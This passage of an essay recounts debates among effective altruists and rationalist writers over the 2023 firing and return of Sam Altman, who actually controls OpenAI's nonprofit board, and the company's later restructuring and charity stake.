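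On December 4, Alexander withdrew his statement that he wasn't sure the scandals canceled out "the effect of saving one life, let alone 200,000." He wrote on *Mistakes*, his public list of errors, that a friend had convinced him it was an unfair exaggeration. His reasons were all about FTX. He argued that destroying $5 billion to $10 billion is very bad at any plausible exchange rate between money and lives, and that fraud also damages trust. He changed nothing he had said about OpenAI, so the correction addressed only part of Lifland's criticism.

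### Splitting the movement, and the boardroom as a test

The ACX reader who asked whether effective altruism should split in two got a good deal of support. One commenter gave to GiveWell but worried that endorsing the wider movement would mean endorsing causes they didn't want to fund. Others thought the association with AI risk was driving away people who would happily pay for bed nets.

Some readers defended keeping AI safety within effective altruism. One commenter knew four people who had set out to prove that AI wasn't dangerous, changed their minds and gone to work on the problem. In this view, the movement's main asset is its habit of investigating causes before dismissing them, and a split would weaken it. Alexander had argued similarly in the essay that people who care about neglected tropical diseases tend to care about pandemics and superintelligent AI too, because they come to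 all three by trying to work out what matters most. A split would have made blame easier to assign but wouldn't have changed who was on OpenAI's board.

One commenter, who liked bed nets because it was easy to check that they worked, asked why these people couldn't handle a boardroom coup if they were smart enough to avert crises far in the future. Alexander asked in reply whether it would be fair to attack climate scientists for failing to stop Donald Trump from winning an election. He added that D'Angelo was still on the board while Altman and Brockman were not.

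The commenter found the comparison weak, arguing that climate scientists don't control elections, whereas effective altruists had controlled four of the six board seats. That count was wrong by any strict test, but another reader soon made a better version of the objection, pointing out that a donation to AI safety is a good investment only if the danger is real and the recipients can reduce it. Someone who donated to climate activists would take little comfort in knowing that climate change is real if the activists kept failing.

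The boardroom failure doesn't make AI any less dangerous, but it bears on whether the people involved could do much about the danger, though it is only a single case. One reader joked that if Altman could outplay them, they wouldn't have much luck against an actual superintelligence.

The crisis helped the movement answer a common accusation, that people who warned about AI wanted regulations to protect the big AI companies from competitors. One commenter replied that OpenAI's board had tried to destroy its own company, and asked what more credible sign of seriousness anyone could want.

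### A weak hand, or a badly played one

Some of the closest analysis of what effective altruists should have done differently appeared in John Salter's EA Forum thread, *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023). On December 2 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, observed that the movement seemed to have tried to play politics with Altman, giving him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him. Its members had mostly avoided criticizing OpenAI, and Toner had apologized for mild criticism she had made in an academic paper. Then the directors had fired Altman by surprise. Dai wasn't sure whether the lesson was to play politics better or to play less of it, or whether effective altruists had been in a weak position and done as well as anyone could expect.

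Gwern replied that the position was weak because Altman had set it up that way. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, overseen the design of its unusual structure and approved its directors. He had also invited Open Philanthropy onto the board, and could have covered its donation of about $30 million himself. The foundation's claim to the seat lapsed after three years, and according to Gwern nobody noticed or cared.

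The directors were reasonable to trust Altman for as long as they did, since a man scheming to control OpenAI would hardly have given a board the power to fire him. Gwern thought Altman had been sincere until the company succeeded beyond anyone's expectations, and had then suffered "giver's remorse" and quietly tried to take the power back. Gwern called the four directors "EA" only for the sake of argument, and added in a footnote that he didn't really agree with the label.

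Dai accepted much of the history but thought the directors could have asked why Altman had given them power. Perhaps he hadn't trusted his future self, in which case they could have discussed it with him early on, asked for stronger safeguards and got advice from people who understood corporate politics. Or perhaps he had once gained status by looking careful about AI and no longer did. Dai also suggested that effective altruists could have stayed off the board and criticized OpenAI from outside, or pressed for a rule that let employees criticize the company in public.

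That last suggestion looks especially good in hindsight, given what Alexander and others reported in 2024 about OpenAI's exit agreements. If employees had felt free to speak, the public might have known why an earlier group left to found Anthropic, and the directors' accusation in November 2023 might not have come as a surprise.

Other members doubted that Altman had knowingly given away so much. Ryan Carey argued that Altman had never given people worried about AI a near majority, and that they came close to one only because two or three other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. Linch thought it more likely than not that at least one of the three departed directors would have opposed removing Toner. Gwern replied with old lists of directors, in which the worried faction seemed to have had a near majority for years, but admitted that one list had to be wrong because it included more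 people than the bylaws allowed.

A LessWrong user later wrote that OpenAI had received Open Philanthropy's money in exchange for the seat and, more importantly, its endorsement, which attracted talented recruits and quieted people who might otherwise have denounced the company. If this is right, Altman wasn't simply giving power away, which mostly answers Gwern's question about why he did it.

### The damage to AI safety's reputation

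Effective altruists expected the failure to hurt them. In Fermi–Dirac Distribution's thread, a member wrote on the day Altman returned that the crisis had divided the AI safety community from OpenAI's staff and, to some extent, from Silicon Valley as a whole. Another feared it would strengthen the less cautious people inside the company.

In *Dialogue on the Claim* (2023), written while Altman still seemed headed for Microsoft, two LessWrong users had already argued over how much this mattered. The optimist conceded that the board had handled its public relations badly and used up some of the movement's goodwill, but argued that a leading AI company was falling apart and that Microsoft's bureaucracy would probably slow down whoever moved there. The optimist valued a slower race far more than a good reputation, and added that effective altruists had also panicked about their image after FTX,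 then found a year later that the damage wasn't so bad.

The pessimist answered that some of the damage from FTX would be hard to see, such as government jobs that people didn't get and advice that officials ignored. The pessimist then imagined that researchers had found a better but more expensive way to make AI safe. Jan Leike might be convinced but wary after the firing, and Sutskever might hesitate to promote the idea among colleagues who resented the "doomers." Officials in Washington might avoid the idea's supporters. The pessimist declined to give a number for how much the crisis had raised the chance of something like this.

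The optimists' case collapsed within 36 hours, and one of them added a note: "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." Altman was back and the company was intact, so a slower AI race no longer offset the lost goodwill.

The size of that loss is hard to judge. An ACX commenter mentioned surveys by effective altruists that found almost nobody in the general public knew what the movement was. If so, any harm was probably concentrated among people in technology and politics, whose opinions mattered more to AI safety. In March 2024, an EA Forum commenter on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* judged that Altman's reputation had also taken a large hit, though he had won the battle and a very strong grip on OpenAI. Alexander seems to have worried more about FTX than about OpenAI. In *Against learning from dramatic events*, written after the crisis, he called the Bankman-Fried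 affair the biggest disaster the movement had ever faced.

By 2026 some of the harshest criticism of effective altruists came from within AI safety. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, faulted them for supplying early money and talent to two leading AI companies. titotal had raised a similar objection in 2023. Alexander replied that without people who worked with the companies, Anthropic wouldn't exist and the remaining labs would hardly bother with safety. He pointed to the large amount of computing power for Leike's safety research at Anthropic and the billions of dollars behind Sutskever's new company.

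Alexander was defending his own side, but those examples count against the pessimist's story, which had featured the same two researchers. The crisis didn't end their work on safety or stop them from finding backers, though they had to leave OpenAI to continue that work.

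## What readers concluded about who controls an AI lab

The lawyers who reviewed Altman's firing agreed that OpenAI's board had the right to fire him, yet he was back within five days. The board had legal control, which is the right to dismiss the chief executive, but lacked practical control, which is the ability to make the dismissal last.

The terms of the Manifold market *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board appear to be politically independent from Sam Altman, OpenAI, Microsoft?*, written soon after the crisis, include a decent test of practical control. The test is whether the board has "actual power over the direction of OpenAI" and uses it for some interest that Altman and his partners don't control. If the board and Altman had a serious conflict and Altman got most of what he wanted, the answer would probably be no. By that standard, the old board had practical control for a day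 or two at most, though it had legal control all week.

The directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't make the staff work under a different chief executive. Microsoft had no formal say, but its job offer made the staff's threat to leave realistic. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised, in installments and mostly as cloud computing credits, so directors who kept the company but lost Microsoft might have struggled to pay for its computers. A good public explanation could have won over some of the people whose cooperation the board needed, but the directors never gave one.

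### "Money trumps principle"

One ACX commenter summed up the crisis as "Money trumps principle." In this reader's view, the people with the money ran the company, and the people with beautiful theories could change only things that didn't matter. The commenter expected AI to make the rich richer, not to wipe anyone out, and was not a disappointed safety advocate. Scientific American told a general audience much the same thing, that the nonprofit board was now subordinate to Altman, and Altman to the financial interests that had reinstated him.

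Others thought the board had lost because it acted in a hurry and then said nothing. If money alone decided the outcome, a board with a well-documented case would have lost too, but nobody can check that because the directors never presented their case. Some evidence suggests that the financial pressure wasn't what surprised them. A commenter on the weekend summary that Mowshowitz posted to LessWrong as thezvi quoted a report in *Time* that the directors had expected pressure from investors and the media. They misjudged the reaction inside the company, partly because senior leaders had come to them with complaints about Altman. The staff complained that they had seen no written evidence.

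Readers disagreed about whether a more skillful board could have won. In the comments on *Dialogue on the Claim*, one LessWrong user thought the directors could have avoided much of the anger in Silicon Valley by letting Altman leave with an excuse such as "to spend more time with his family." Another replied that Altman would never have agreed. Someone answered that the board could have cited a conflict of interest instead, but conceded that if Altman wouldn't cooperate with even a graceful exit, the board had never really had any power, and it was good that the pretense was gone. Yet another reader suspected that the board's power was real but not decisive, and probably shrinking. If so, using what remained on one attempt might have been reasonable.

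The board's silence and the money at stake for employees probably made each other more damaging. Employees with nowhere else to go will usually wait a few weeks for an explanation, but OpenAI's employees had a standing job offer and a pending share sale, so they didn't have to. The offer might have tempted fewer of them if they had read Sutskever's memo about Altman first. The board's haste and silence explain fairly well why it lost within five days, but the money better explains why even a well-prepared board would have had a hard time.

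### One crisis as one data point

In January 2024 Alexander argued in *Against learning from dramatic events* that people shouldn't change their minds much because of a single event, even a very important one. He began with the question of whether COVID had leaked from a laboratory. Suppose you think the chance per decade of a lab leak causing a pandemic is either 33 percent or 10 percent, and that both figures are equally likely. Your overall estimate is about 21 percent. If you learn that COVID was a lab leak, you should become 76 percent confident in the higher figure, and your estimate rises to 27.5 percent. If you learn that it wasn't, your estimate falls to about 20 percent. Anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5 percent should probably ban it at 20 percent too, so the answer about COVID matters less than people think.

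He argued the same about terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, someone could have used the sizes of past attacks to predict an enormous one about every fifty years, and decided how much to spend on preventing it. The attack would then have given that person little reason to change the budget.

Alexander then turned to effective altruism and admitted that this part was defensive. He ranked the OpenAI board as the movement's second-biggest disaster, after FTX, and listed the lessons people had drawn from each.

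| Lessons from FTX | Lessons from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof | Don't accuse a chief executive of deception without proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Boards that are too strong are dangerous |
| Keep quiet until a good lawyer tells you to speak | Tell your side immediately, or everyone will turn against you |
| Do the right thing and forget about clever strategy | Play corporate politics well, or you will lose at once |

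Alexander didn't deny that effective altruists had "screwed up both times." But he thought a movement that reacts as hard as it can to each failure will "yo-yo back and forth forever." In his view, the right policy lay somewhere in between, and people could find it only by looking at many cases.

An EA Forum member called this list an annoying strawman of the criticism the movement had received, though the member agreed with the general point. An ACX commenter made a more serious objection, asking how many billion-dollar frauds motivated by effective altruism Alexander had expected per decade. The commenter saw some sleight of hand in doing the math for lab leaks but not for the events he felt defensive about. The complaint is fair, because Alexander's advice works for people who already had a sensible estimate, and probably very few readers had ever estimated how often a charity's board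 could fire a popular chief executive without having to reverse the decision.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks it equally likely that boards succeed in 20 percent or 60 percent of such attempts, so the reader's expected success rate is 40 percent. Then one board fails. Failure had an 80 percent chance under the low rate and a 40 percent chance under the high one, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favor of the low rate. The expected success rate falls to about 33 percent, which is two-thirds of 20 percent plus one-third of 60 percent. The reader should be somewhat more pessimistic about boards, but has no reason to give up on them.

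The result depends heavily on the reader's starting beliefs. If the optimistic theory had been that boards succeed 99 percent of the time, because the law is on their side, a single failure would have made the pessimistic theory 80 times as likely as the optimistic one. Alexander allowed for this, writing that one event should change your mind a lot if you had thought it nearly impossible, if it exposes a flaw in how you thought the world worked, or if it tells you about a particular person, such as a spouse who cheats at the first opportunity. Readers who had assumed that the right to fire Altman gave the board control of OpenAI had good reason to drop that assumption. They also learned much more about Altman and OpenAI's staff than about boards in general.

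His commenters suggested other reasons to learn more from a dramatic event. One was that a dramatic event usually leaves far more evidence than an ordinary one, so people can study how it happened as well as count it as one more case. This applies to OpenAI, where a lawsuit later produced sworn testimony. Another commenter noted that everyone else learns from the event too, which can make a repeat much more or much less likely. After November 2023, employees at any AI company knew that a mass threat to quit could reverse a firing, and investors knew that a charity's board might actually use its powers.

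### Whether the firing made AI safer

Some readers cared more about whether the firing had reduced the danger from AI than about who had won. When Altman was fired, Manifold user Jonas Vollmer opened a market titled *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* He would poll people he considered trustworthy on the question and settle the market by the majority answer, "reduced" or "increased." He later clarified that Altman's return wouldn't cancel the market, because the question was whether the decision to fire him had set off events that made AI more or less risky.

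Vollmer said he might poll people at Constellation, a Berkeley center where many AI safety researchers work. Traders therefore had to predict what a group of safety researchers would think, which isn't quite the same as predicting how the risk had changed. One trader asked whether "AI risk" meant human extinction or more mundane harms, since the firing could have reduced one and increased the other. Another answered that on Manifold the term nearly always meant catastrophe.

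A saved copy of the market shows a 20 percent chance that the poll would answer "reduced." Traders who disagreed with this estimate mostly argued that the crisis had shown governments that AI companies couldn't regulate themselves. They also thought the old board had been too weak for its loss to matter much. One expected that without the firing, the directors would have slowly lost control while hardly anyone noticed. On the other side, a trader suggested the board could have waited and prepared a better message, or only cut Altman's pay or moved him to another job. Someone also worried that AI companies would now avoid appointing directors concerned about extinction.

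Alexander discussed the same market in *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* and found the pessimistic case very strong. In that case, everything was back where it started, except that AI companies now had a grudge against effective altruists and anyone else worried about AI. The optimistic case, which he found weaker, was that the firing had stopped Altman from taking over the board, so even a compromise board was a modest success.

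The optimistic case depended on who joined that board. Alexander imagined each of the three interim directors choosing two more. D'Angelo, if he was worried about AI, might pick two people who shared his concern, Taylor two businesspeople, and Summers two people without strong views to break ties. But he also thought the three might simply be people known for being good at boards. Forecasters seemed to agree, since they were betting on almost no prominent safety advocates.

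The optimist in *Dialogue on the Claim* counted on Microsoft's bureaucracy to slow Altman down, so the argument depended on whether he would have practical control there. The pessimist expected Microsoft to give him whatever he wanted, because he was its best chance of dominating AI, and noted that Nadella had cited LinkedIn and GitHub as businesses that ran fairly independently. The optimist found the LinkedIn example funny, thinking the site had peaked just before Microsoft bought it. The pessimist conceded the point but still predicted that Altman's group would produce new GPT models at least as fast as before.

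Because Altman returned, nobody found out who was right. But the optimist's forecast had assumed that the board's control of OpenAI was secure, and that assumption proved wrong before Microsoft's bureaucracy could matter.

### What the charity's control was worth

In March 2025, Alexander returned to the question of control in *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an Astral Codex Ten post based on information from someone who had studied the deal closely but wasn't an insider. OpenAI wanted to free its business from the charity's control, probably in part because the 2023 firing had shown investors that this control was a real danger to them. Altman had since replaced most of the idealists on the board with "standard Silicon Valley business types," but even these directors had a legal duty to put humanity's interests above the shareholders'. Alexander called this duty a fig leaf but guessed that it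 still made investors nervous. Some had invested on the condition that the structure would change.

The plan was for a new company to buy OpenAI from the charity with its own shares. Alexander admitted that this had first struck him as a perpetual motion machine, and he explained it with an example. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the charity's awkward control and would be worth $100 billion without it. The new company offers the charity 40 percent of its shares. The charity then has $40 billion of stock in exchange for a $30 billion asset, and the other shareholders have $60 billion. The $70 billion gain in this example comes entirely from ending the charity's control, so the board's power to interfere had been costing investors that amount.

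Even a friendly board couldn't legally sell the company for less than it was worth. Altman had suggested a price of $40 billion, and Musk then offered $97.4 billion, which made the lower figure harder to defend to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Another argument was that the charity shouldn't sell at any price, because its purpose was to create AI that benefits humanity, which is different from giving money to hospitals and schools.

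One commenter agreed and said the right price was infinite, because the charity had no better way to pursue its mission than to govern a leading AI company. Another replied that this was true only if the board had a plan to make OpenAI's work more beneficial. The directors had shown no sign of one, so in this commenter's view they might as well take the $100 billion. Arguments about the firing tended to overlook this reply's point that a board can have both legal and practical control and still make no difference if it doesn't know what it wants the company to do.

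One reader wrote that if the charity refused to give up control, all the employees would quit and join "ClosedAI down the street," leaving the charity with no money and no influence. Another thought this underestimated the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, customers and income, and asked whether a large group of Google employees could leave and become a trillion-dollar company overnight. A third pointed out that something like this had almost happened when the board fired Altman in 2023, but wondered whether a board that cared only about the mission should have let the employees who didn't believe in it leave, and kept everything they left behind.

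In November 2023, the directors could have let OpenAI's staff leave. They would have kept the models and the name but needed new people to run the models and new money to pay for the computers, perhaps with Microsoft as a competitor. It would have been a huge gamble, though not an obviously absurd one for a charity with no duty to make a profit.

Astral Codex Ten also compared OpenAI with Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose three of the five directors. The trustees pick their own successors without asking investors. In March 2025 the trust had only three trustees instead of five and seemed to be late in choosing directors. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had argued that the trust might be powerless, because a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule it. Anthropic's defenders answered that the company needed some protection in case the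 trustees became unreasonable, and that many of the stockholders cared about safety themselves. Alexander thought the trust had had no reason to interfere because Anthropic was doing well, so its power was untested. One commenter concluded that a boardroom drama at Anthropic was much more likely than they had assumed.

### The restructuring OpenAI completed

OpenAI dropped the full buyout in May 2025 and announced that the charity would stay in control, but it still wanted to remove the limits on investors' profits. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman argued that many companies would build AGI, so no single one would make the trillions that OpenAI had once expected, and the charity would give up less by removing the limits. The newsletter's writer doubted this, because investors would have no reason to push for the removal of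 limits that OpenAI was never going to reach.

That September, Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the charity would keep its authority and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must consider its stated mission and other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. OpenAI completed the change in October, after what Taylor described as nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general.

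The charity still has strong formal powers. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, now called OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. A Foundation committee also oversees safety and security across the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The other Foundation directors serve on both boards, including Altman, who had to give up his seat in the 2023 deal. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

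The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is weaker than it sounds, because its own directors hold most of those seats and would mostly be replacing themselves. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, thought in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity had given up most of its claim on future profits and presumably much of its control. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors the company, asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk."

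The Foundation held 26 percent of the Group when the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) summarizes a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained. The filing valued the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, which made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year.

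Musk sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. Astral Codex Ten cited an estimate by the podcaster Rob Wiblin that Musk had a 45 percent chance of winning. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI took a first step toward selling shares to the public the next month, valued at $852 billion and still "technically under the control of a nonprofit." If the sale goes ahead, a future board that wants to fire the chief executive will have to contend with public shareholders as well as the staff and Microsoft.
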